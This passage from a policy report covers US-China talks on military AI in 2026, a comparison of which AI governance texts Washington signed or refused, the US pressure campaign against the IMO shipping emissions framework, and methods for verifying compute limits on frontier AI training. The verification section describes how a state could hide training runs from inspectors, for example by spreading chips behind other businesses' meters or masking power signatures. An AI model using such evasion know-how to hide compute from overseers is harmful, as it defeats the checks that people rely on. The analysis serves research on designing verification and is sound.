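| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No final deal on the tariff cuts; tighter American chip limits three days earlier | "Minimum guardrails" and the military understanding, in officials' remarks |

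The September extension moved the truce's expiry to January 10, 2027. It was short partly because both sides still had complaints. Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and American officials said deliveries of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, were also falling short. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) says the extension left the hard questions for the next round. China did agree to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

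The tariff cuts were still unfinished when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, only on November 13. American officials had said before the Shenzhen meeting that they would not announce an agreement on the cuts. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that both the cuts and the truce will be left to the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

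Washington also tried to slow China's AI industry in the same week that it discussed AI's dangers with China's president. On November 16 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that there were few Chinese orders for it. He saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the talks, arguing that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models and that competition would not affect the military understanding.

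### Did trade make the AI talks possible?

The same officials handled trade and AI. In September the two countries' teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the extension of the trade truce and, two months later, the understanding on military AI. The truce also gave the presidents a reason to plan four meetings in one year. During a tariff war, they would probably have had fewer chances to discuss AI.

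It is harder to show that one side made trade concessions in exchange for the AI understandings. None of the published terms makes one subject conditional on the other, and the two did not advance together. In May the governments agreed on a trade board but on nothing about AI. In November American officials reported more agreement on AI than before, even though the trade talks had produced nothing final and the United States had just tightened its chip controls. Similarly, Biden got Xi to agree on nuclear weapons six months after raising tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips.

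Another plausible cause of the September results is the preceding weeks of warnings about AI from prominent people in technology and politics, which gave both leaders a reason to show some concern. A dialogue and a telephone line also require little of either government, so neither needed much in return. The trade talks seem to have provided the meetings and the negotiators, but neither side seems to have made trade concessions to get these results. If the truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue stops with it, the AI talks depended on trade more than the record so far suggests.

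### Why two parties may be easier than eighty

A government that dislikes global rules can still have good reasons to negotiate with one rival. In a large forum, it often has to accept or refuse a text that others have shaped, as the United States did with the Paris statement, and in the UN General Assembly it can be outvoted. In talks between two governments, both must consent to everything in the agreement, so Xi could not, for instance, commit Trump to the UN's Global Dialogue.

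Each side also gets restraint from the other in return for its own. If the United States promised 45 other governments that its commanders would make the decisions, few of them could offer a comparable limit on forces that threaten the United States, but China can. Either country can also stop complying if the other does, which gives both a reason to continue, provided that each can tell what the other is doing.

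The counterpart must also be able to do what it promises not to do. Most of the strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so a limit on frontier models that both governments enforced would cover much of the field. A similar promise from a country with no such company would change little. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) makes this point in its title but adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

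These advantages help explain why Washington and Beijing could both refuse the A Coruña text, with its emphasis on human responsibility, and then discuss a similar principle nine months later. But two-party talks leave out other governments that use military AI, including Russia, Israel and Ukraine. They also have no chair to press for a single text, so each government can publish its own version or none. And they depend heavily on the two leaders. Ng reported that in Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

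## What separates the texts the United States signed from those it refused

Of the texts in the table below, the United States joined all those it considered under President Biden and about half of those it considered under President Trump. "None known" in the trade column means no public evidence links the decision to trade.

| Date | President | Forum | What the text asked | Trade context | US decision |
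|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Trump | OECD | Broad principles for trustworthy AI | None known | Joined |
| May 2020 | Trump | Global Partnership on AI | Expert groups that set no standards | None known | Joined after first staying out |
| February 2023, September 2024 | Biden | REAIM, The Hague and Seoul | Human responsibility for military AI | None known | Endorsed both |
| November 2023, May 2024 | Biden | AI summits, Bletchley and Seoul | Joint work on risks, tests and thresholds | None known | Signed |
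| Late 2024 | Biden | UN General Assembly | A report on military AI; talks on autonomous weapons | None known | Voted for both |
| February 2025 | Trump | AI summit, Paris | Inclusive, sustainable AI; support for two UN bodies | New American steel tariffs | Refused |
| August 2025 | Trump | UN General Assembly | Terms for the same two UN bodies | None known | Let it pass without a vote |
| December 2025 | Trump | UN General Assembly | A meeting on military AI; work toward rules on autonomous weapons | None known | Voted against both |
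| December 2025 | Trump | Pax Silica | Secure supply chains for AI | Access to American technology | Led it |
| February 4–5, 2026 | Trump | REAIM, A Coruña | Training, records and clear responsibility | Tension with Europe | Refused |
| February 12, 2026 | Trump | UN General Assembly | Approval of the scientific panel's members | None known | Voted against |
| February 21, 2026 | Trump | AI summit, New Delhi | Voluntary projects on access and security | Tariff cuts; India in Pax Silica | Signed |
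| June 2026 | Trump | G7, Evian | More discussion of frontier AI | Dispute over access to American models | Joined |
| September 2026 | Trump | Call for Control | Mandatory testing; a possible global body | None known | Did not sign |
| September 2026 | Trump | Talks with China | A dialogue and an incident channel | Trade truce extended | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Trump | Paris Call | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None known | Did not sign |

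Five things could explain why the United States signed some texts and refused others: the president in office, the content of the text, the forum and its host, trade, and a dislike of verification.

### Three decisions in February 2026

Within about two weeks in February 2026, the Trump administration refused the A Coruña text on military AI, voted against the proposed members of the UN's scientific panel and signed the New Delhi declaration. A change of president can't explain the different decisions, and neither can a dislike of verification, because none of the three texts would have let anyone check what the United States was doing.

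The other explanations are all consistent with two of the decisions, the US rejection of the panel and its signing of the New Delhi text. The panel belonged to the UN, would publish official assessments of AI and had no known connection with a trade deal. The New Delhi text supported no UN body, and India had just agreed on a trade framework with Washington.

The American refusal to sign at A Coruña is harder to explain. Washington opposed global governance, but this summit was outside the UN, its text was voluntary, and many of its recommendations resembled those the United States had promoted in 2023. The military subject may have made the difference, since the American delegation had told the UN a few months earlier that it feared centralized control over American soldiers. Yet in November, by Treasury Secretary Bessent's account, Trump agreed on a similar principle with Xi, who could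 offer comparable limits in return.

### The president and the text

The UN votes are the best evidence that the president matters. The same two governments sponsored the resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, but the United States voted for the first and against the second. The comparison is imperfect because the first text asked for a report and the second called a meeting. Bruun and colleagues record the same reversal on autonomous weapons, which they attribute partly to the change of administration and partly to geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. The REAIM summits also suggest that the president matters.

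However, Trump also joined the OECD Principles and the Global Partnership on AI in his first term, and the New Delhi declaration in his second. Biden's record of signing everything may make him seem more willing to sign than he was. His officials helped negotiate many of these texts, and the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Britain and France opposed, came up only after he left office.

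For the Trump years, the content of the text explains more decisions than any other factor. The United States refused the Paris statement of 2025, the UN resolutions on the scientific panel and the Call for Control, each of which supported an international body that might later set rules for American companies or armed forces. It accepted the OECD Principles, the New Delhi declaration and the G7 paragraph, which created or endorsed no such body. The Global Partnership is especially good evidence because the same administration first declined to join, then joined within months, after the partnership had given up any role in setting standards.

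A Coruña and the August 2025 resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue don't fit. The United States let the resolution pass, but Bruun and colleagues report that it rejected the dialogue in the Security Council a month later and then stayed away from the launch. The terms had not changed in between. Perhaps officials had not settled their policy by August, or thought a lone objection was not worth the trouble.

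In hindsight, an analyst can also find a reason in the text for almost any refusal, because a long declaration nearly always contains some phrase that an administration might dislike. An explanation based on the text is convincing only if it would have predicted the decision beforehand, and for A Coruña that prediction would have been wrong.

### The forum and the host

The second Trump administration has voted against five AI texts in the General Assembly and its committees. It has been more willing to agree in small groups. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) describes a G7 summit apparently designed to produce achievable results through restricted cooperation rather than comprehensive declarations. On the evening the summit ended, Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran at Versailles. The two governments had negotiated it mostly outside the G7. He evidently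 does not object to non-binding texts in general.

But differences between forums can't be the reason the United States accepted some texts in a series and refused others. It endorsed two REAIM texts but refused the third, and it refused the Paris statement but signed the next one in New Delhi. The host is an even weaker explanation. France hosted the 2025 Paris summit, the G7 summit and the meeting that produced the Paris Call, and the United States joined only the G7 text.

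It is also hard to tell whether the forum or the content of a text explains the US decision, because General Assembly texts on AI usually give the UN a role. The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons helps a little, because the United States accepted more UN-backed talks there, in a forum where no one could outvote it.

### Verification

The 2025 Paris statement and the A Coruña text had no provision for checking compliance, so a dislike of verification can't explain why the United States refused them. The two texts from autumn 2026 do mention verification. But the Call for Control also proposed a new international institution, and the Paris Call welcomed the Call for Control, so the administration had other reasons not to sign them.

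The administration is willing to check on others. It wants verifiable arms control, and it requires foreign buyers of advanced chips to report on their security. It is not yet clear whether it would accept checks on American laboratories or forces in return, because no government has offered it a text with strict mutual checks and no global body.

### Three kinds of trade leverage

Trade is a poor general explanation for which texts the United States signed. South Korea helped found both REAIM and Pax Silica, yet the United States refused the A Coruña text less than two months after launching Pax Silica with South Korea. Britain and Japan, also founders of Pax Silica, signed the Paris Call, and the United States did not join them. But "trade leverage" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

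The United States can use trade to get other governments to sign its own texts. It mostly does this by offering chips, models and finance. The closest case to pressure is India, which joined Pax Silica soon after Trump announced lower tariffs. There is no public record of a threat to punish a government for staying out of Pax Silica.

Other governments can offer the United States something in return for its signature. The New Delhi declaration is the only summit text for which this is plausible, and no official has linked that signature to the trade deal. Concessions on wording are more visible. The Global Partnership's founders accepted a narrower role for the partnership in 2020, and India left out the UN bodies mentioned in the Paris text.

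Finally, the United States can press others to drop a text it dislikes. The evidence that it has done this on AI is thin. Late in 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the EU's AI Act and delay parts of it. Bruun and colleagues note that some commentators blamed "intense lobbying" by the United States and by companies. But the AI Act is a binding law, and lobbying against a law is ordinary diplomacy. The clearest example of coercion comes from talks on shipping emissions.

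### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping, an industry that produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 its members set a target of net-zero shipping emissions by about 2050. Their plan to meet it is the Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to a binding treaty on pollution from ships.

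According to Zaritsky and Patrick's *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (2026), the framework would set two standards for the emissions from a large ship's fuel, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten every year. A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay a fee into a fund run by the IMO, and a ship that missed both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher shipping costs. The IMO expected to collect $11 billion to $13 billion a year, according to Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025).

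American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan. Sixty-three delegations still endorsed it, and formal adoption was due that October.

The administration then made its threats more specific. In August, four cabinet secretaries issued the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (US Department of Energy, 2025), which called the framework a global carbon tax that would benefit China and put other IMO members "on notice" that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed. Mcarthur (2025) reported in *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal* that on October 10, days before the meeting, three secretaries said they were considering visa restrictions and other penalties for countries that supported the framework. The other threats included tariffs, port fees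 and sanctions on officials.

Diplomats also described private threats. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, New York Times) cites nine who spoke anonymously. They said American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they might never enter the United States again. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly called several governments himself. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from Europeans, including a threat to the visas of negotiators' relatives.

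The White House, the State Department and the Energy Department denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but they acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said with some pride that he and other Trump officials had heard approval was a foregone conclusion and took this as a challenge, and that he personally spoke to officials in about 20 countries. Both sides agree that the pressure campaign included public threats of penalties, but they disagree about what American officials said in private.

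On October 17 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. Only the 108 parties to the relevant part of the treaty could have voted on the framework itself, but another 27 delegations could vote on the adjournment because it was procedural. The adjournment also made it easier for nervous governments to help Washington, since they didn't have to formally reject the climate rules. Some countries that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

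It is unclear how many votes the threats changed. A State Department official said American cooperation with Saudi Arabia had helped governments with their own doubts to oppose the fee, and some surely had doubts. But the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP he had never experienced such a meeting in his 28 years there. The motion would have failed if five votes had shifted from yes to no.

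### What has happened to the shipping plan since

The framework survived for another year. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that it was still the only agreed basis for talks in May 2026. The framework also remained largely intact after talks in September, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it.

The United States continued to oppose the IMO's net-zero framework. On November 11 Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said it "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced", according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). She wanted voluntary compliance, no IMO fund and a single emissions target that recognized liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter. She later threatened sanctions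 on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

The IMO's environment committee ended its session on December 4 without voting on the framework. Members instead approved a three-page outline for a new text, though Dominguez told them, "It is not agreed text." Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists concessions including a single emissions standard that would replace the two for an unspecified period. The outline gives no new targets. Companies that miss the standard could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.

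Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that talks in April 2027 will focus on the new text. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

Pressure from the shipping industry, as well as from the United States, contributed to the retreat. *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a coalition of 107 shipping organizations asked governments for an alternative framework during the December session. Most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, still support the original framework. The United States has won at least two years' delay and a weaker starting point for the next talks, but it has not yet persuaded the others to give up mandatory rules.

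The United States had a reason to threaten other governments over shipping. The IMO could have adopted binding fees over American objections, and American importers would have paid part of the cost. The United States has no such reason with an AI declaration, which it can avoid by not signing. That probably explains why there is no public evidence of comparable threats over the A Coruña text or the Call for Control. If governments proposed binding AI rules that would cost American companies money wherever they did business, the shipping case would be a much better guide to how the United States would respond.

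### The limits of the comparison

Sixteen rows are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, because the same few officials made many of the decisions. The possible causes also tend to occur together. The New Delhi case combined a mild text, a forum outside the UN and a new trade deal, so nobody can tell from it alone which was necessary.

The record is also incomplete. The administration never explained its decisions on Paris or A Coruña, and its private reasons may differ from those that best fit the evidence. It is not known whether Norway and Finland asked Washington to sign the Call for Control. The table also excludes drafts that hosts abandoned early because American officials objected, which may make Washington look more agreeable than it was.

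### What to expect from later administrations

The Trump administration will probably sign the declaration at the Geneva summit in June 2027 if the text creates no international body and endorses none of the UN's. It will probably refuse if the text supports the Global Dialogue. If it signed a text that backs the dialogue, or refused one as mild as the New Delhi text, that would show that content matters less than the record so far suggests. Refusing a mild text would also point to the host or a trade dispute as the reason.

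If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, the United States will probably vote for UN resolutions on military AI again and return to REAIM. If it instead votes against a resolution worded much like the 2024 one, that would mean both parties had turned away from UN work on AI. A vote against the resolution on AI in nuclear command would be much weaker evidence of that, since Britain and France oppose it too.

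A Republican successor is harder to predict, because every Republican decision in the table was Trump's. His first term suggests that another Republican might accept general principles and expert groups, as long as neither led to binding rules. If that president supported the UN's scientific panel, the earlier hostility to it was probably Trump's rather than his party's.

Under any president, a trade deal will probably help a host get an American signature on a harmless text, but not on one the administration opposes. If a host with a new trade deal used it to get the Trump administration to endorse a UN role in AI, that would show trade mattering more than it has so far. If Washington sent other governments written warnings before an AI summit, as it did over shipping in August 2025, that would show it had begun to use the same methods against AI declarations.

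## How commitments on frontier AI could be checked

Researchers have worked out how governments might check each other's commitments on frontier AI. To see how much these methods could check, suppose governments agreed to report every training run in their territory that uses at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and FLOP measure its compute, the amount of calculation it uses.

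A large cluster of chips passes that level quickly. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. In practice chips reach only part of their top speed, here 40%. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A run on this cluster would cross the reporting threshold after 29 days. If the cluster's owner didn't report the run, or understated its size, other governments would need a way to find out.

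### Four tasks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how governments could do this. They divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work happened as the company described it;
- confirm that the declared work obeys the rules, for example by running safety tests on the model;
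- make sure that declared data centers are not also doing undeclared work;
- make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips.

The second task matters little for a rule that only requires reports. The other three matter because a cheat would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to notice.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle complete all four tasks, so that several together would give governments a backup if one failed:

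1. *Security features in AI chips* would make the chips log their own activity for confidential analysis.
2. *Network taps* would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. *Analog sensors* would measure physical signs such as power use, while separate, secured computers checked the company's records.
4. *Whistleblower programs* would help employees to report violations.
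5. *Interviews of personnel* would look for lies and inconsistencies.
6. *National intelligence activities* would gather evidence with or without the other side's cooperation.

The first three need a lot of research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. The last three could start soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long many of these methods would take to prepare if governments badly wanted them. The table applies findings from both reports to the sample rule.

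| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centers | Claims that conflict with other evidence | Whatever the owner leaves out | Low | Yes |
| Tracing chips | New chips that disappear | Older chips with unknown owners | Low to medium | Partly |
| Inspecting sites | Missing or extra chips | What the chips calculate; undeclared sites | Medium | Yes |
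| Monitoring on or near chips | Undeclared training at known sites | Undeclared sites | Medium to high | Only the simplest forms |
| Checking training records | False descriptions of a run | Runs without a record | High | Not against a determined state |
| Interviewing staff | Conflicting accounts | Small, well-prepared teams | Medium | Yes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows and will reveal | Small, loyal teams | Low to medium | Yes |

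### Declaring data centers and tracing chips

Checks would begin with a register in which owners of large clusters declared their sites, the number of AI chips at each, and what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up a register of chips and their locations in less than a year. Locations are less sensitive than models or code, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

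Inspectors need a count from another source to check a register, and they can get one from the supply chain. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to its data center.

Older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, although it had looked only for large ones.

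Chips could also help prove their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply to estimate its position. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer answer instead. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years.

Governments could first try simpler checks through export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centers as relatively established, and invasive mainly while inspectors install the equipment. It also proposes a new kind of audit, covering the computing capacity that cloud companies rent to customers. The United States could write such checks into its chip export licenses without negotiating a new agreement.

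### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors at a data center would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone moved chips afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors would therefore probably visit only a sample of sites. Suppose a country has declared 20 sites and is breaking the rule at one of them. If inspectors choose five sites at random each year, they have a 25% chance of visiting the violating site each year. The chance of missing it three years in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the chance of finding it within three years is about 58%. This assumes that the violation continues and that inspectors recognize it when they arrive.

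Inspectors could raise the three-year figure to 75% by never visiting a site twice, but after one visit its operator would know they weren't coming back. Spreading the work across several sites makes discovery more likely. If four of the 20 sites take part, inspectors have about a 72% chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year.

Whether a 25% chance of being caught deters cheating depends on the penalty. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a standard result from inspection theory, that a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is smaller than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. At 25%, the penalty would have to be at least three times the gain to deter cheating. A declaration whose only penalty is embarrassment is unlikely to meet that threshold.

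### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites from random visits to declared ones, but satellites can find the largest undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their large cooling equipment looks out of place on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The researchers could not rule out that facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could stay hidden if their operators actively concealed them.

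The sample rule covers runs that need far fewer chips. By the arithmetic above, about 3,200 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 800 could do it in a year. Satellites would probably not detect a cluster of either size.

A government could also divide the chips among many buildings. In distributed training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall studied whether electricity data could expose such groups in the United States. Even 16 chips use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes, so they would stand out on their own meter. Power companies have found similar loads before. A utility in British Columbia compared readings from different parts of its grid to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

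A more careful violator would put the chips behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are big enough for a group of 16. Parshall calculates how many random inspections would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years:

| Size of hidden run | Groups of 16 chips needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
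| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,650 |

A rule set at 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to enforce against hidden groups than the sample rule, because the larger run needs more sites and is therefore easier to catch. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Parshall's estimates leave out sites that generate their own power. They also assume that power companies provide honest data and that inspectors never overlook a group they visit. An American agency might get such data when searching the United States, but American inspectors searching China would depend on Chinese utilities for it.

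### Monitoring on or near the chips

A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or running a finished one for users (inference), so inspectors need measurements to tell the two apart.

Chips could supply the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. However, the inspector would have to trust a chip that the other side controls and may have designed. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and note that in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

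Network taps avoid some of this problem because inspectors could add them to existing clusters. But the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the equipment that connects the chips, and taps can't read encrypted traffic without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Someone must still analyze the record, and the method does not address undeclared chips.

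A power meter on the building's supply is much less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

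They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each round of training. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, this method also took 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

These results are promising but come from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The meter also shows only that training is under way, so an inspector applying the sample rule would still have to work out whether the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

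Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users in text, but the groups could not exchange updates quickly enough for an ordinary large training run. Existing network equipment, cameras and inspections would be enough to enforce this, without anyone reading the company's code. The limits could interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video, and they may stop working as distributed training methods improve.

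### Comparing a declaration with the chips' activity

An inspector can look for undeclared work at a known site by adding up all the computation its chips did and subtracting what the company has explained. Suppose the company with 10,000 chips declares one run of 10^25 FLOP over the 90 days, but power readings suggest its chips ran at 40% of their top speed throughout.

The declared run does not account for all the calculations it required. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The inspector's account would then be:

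| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Total performed by the chips | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Declared training run | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Repeated calculations in that run | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The unexplained part is large enough for another reportable run, but the chips may have been serving customers instead, so the inspector would next ask for records of that work.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 40%. If the power readings showed only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their top speed, the total would lie between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference larger than an entire reportable run. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips are suited to agreements in which a small amount of undeclared compute would do little harm.

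Inspectors must also check that the declared run happened as described. The company would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data, code and settings that turned each copy into the next. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training on their own secured computers and check whether they get the same result. Repeating only a few intervals takes far less compute than the original run.

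Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because large clusters introduce tiny numerical differences even when no one cheats. A company might also invent a record that passes the test. *OVIG* (2026) addresses the numerical differences with a method that tolerates ordinary variation when comparing the steps of a run. Cryptography could offer stronger proof, but *OVIG* describes current systems as still requiring too much computation for routine training of large models.

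*Training Witnesses* (2026) instead proposes a cryptographic record of a training run that the company can add entries to but not remove them from. Inspectors could use it to confirm whether a particular piece of data was part of the training. That would help more with a rule against training on dangerous biological data, for example, than with a limit on compute.

### Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers

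Many people may know about a violation even if it leaves no trace in the machines. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as the staff who build and maintain data centers.

Besides a telephone number for complaints, Baker and colleagues recommend letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, since employees can't report a false statement they have never read. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder for a company or government to silence them and avoids singling out those who have something to say. Anonymity and financial rewards could encourage more employees to come forward. The confidential channels that governments promised in the Paris Call would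 be a modest start.

Interviews can reveal what employees did not mean to disclose. For example, an engineer might describe three months of work on a model that the company never declared, and the inspector could then ask about that model. An agreed list of topics would keep the questions away from trade secrets.

Both methods are cheap and have precedents in other fields, but a government can limit a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Automation could make this easier by reducing the number of people a project needs. Intelligence agencies may still find such a project, as they have often done for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but other countries may be unable to check their evidence.

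### Trade secrets and spying

The strongest checks require the most sensitive information. Inspectors need the model, its data and its code to repeat part of a training run, and anyone who stole these would have much of what a rival spent billions of dollars to build. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. This danger is greater for military systems.

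Baker and colleagues propose a computing center that each side secures against the other. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the building, block radio signals and search people as they left. Large amounts of secret data could go in, but only a brief answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out.

The two sides would also have to agree on the design of every sensor and take some apart at random to look for hidden functions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a small version of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. The trial shows a willing company can cooperate in this way, but the participants were not trying to defeat each other, whereas rival governments would be. Those governments have not yet built a center that both trust.

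### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments need not wait for better technology, because physical access can often substitute for it. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a cluster can work out what the cluster is doing without a sophisticated sensor. Cameras and regular visits can show that chips have stayed in place even if the chips can't report their own location.

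In the extreme case, inspectors can make sure chips are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever inspectors lacked a reliable way to rule out forbidden work. Switching off chips that were serving customers would be very expensive for a company.

The argument is convincing for declared sites, but each substitution gives foreigners a closer look at the company's secrets, which is a serious drawback. Given its votes at the UN, the Trump administration would almost certainly not let foreign inspectors read OpenAI's code. It would find a register of chips or a power meter outside the building easier to accept. Access also can't reveal hidden sites, because inspectors must know where a building is before they can ask to enter it.

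### Cheaper training and smaller runs

Any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and better chips let them fit that compute into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will stop working first, while inspectors could still track new chips and monitor known facilities.

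Gan's economic model shows how growing compute could weaken a stricter agreement, in which two rival countries pause frontier development. The follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the follower would need less than six months after two years. The other country would then have less time to detect the work and respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring. With Gan's illustrative numbers, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to about 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country stands to gain, but the model shows why cheap methods such as power meters matter.

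Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement could hold back a particular capability forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models at any given time, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap. A government that accepts this view has to keep revising its threshold for which models are covered.

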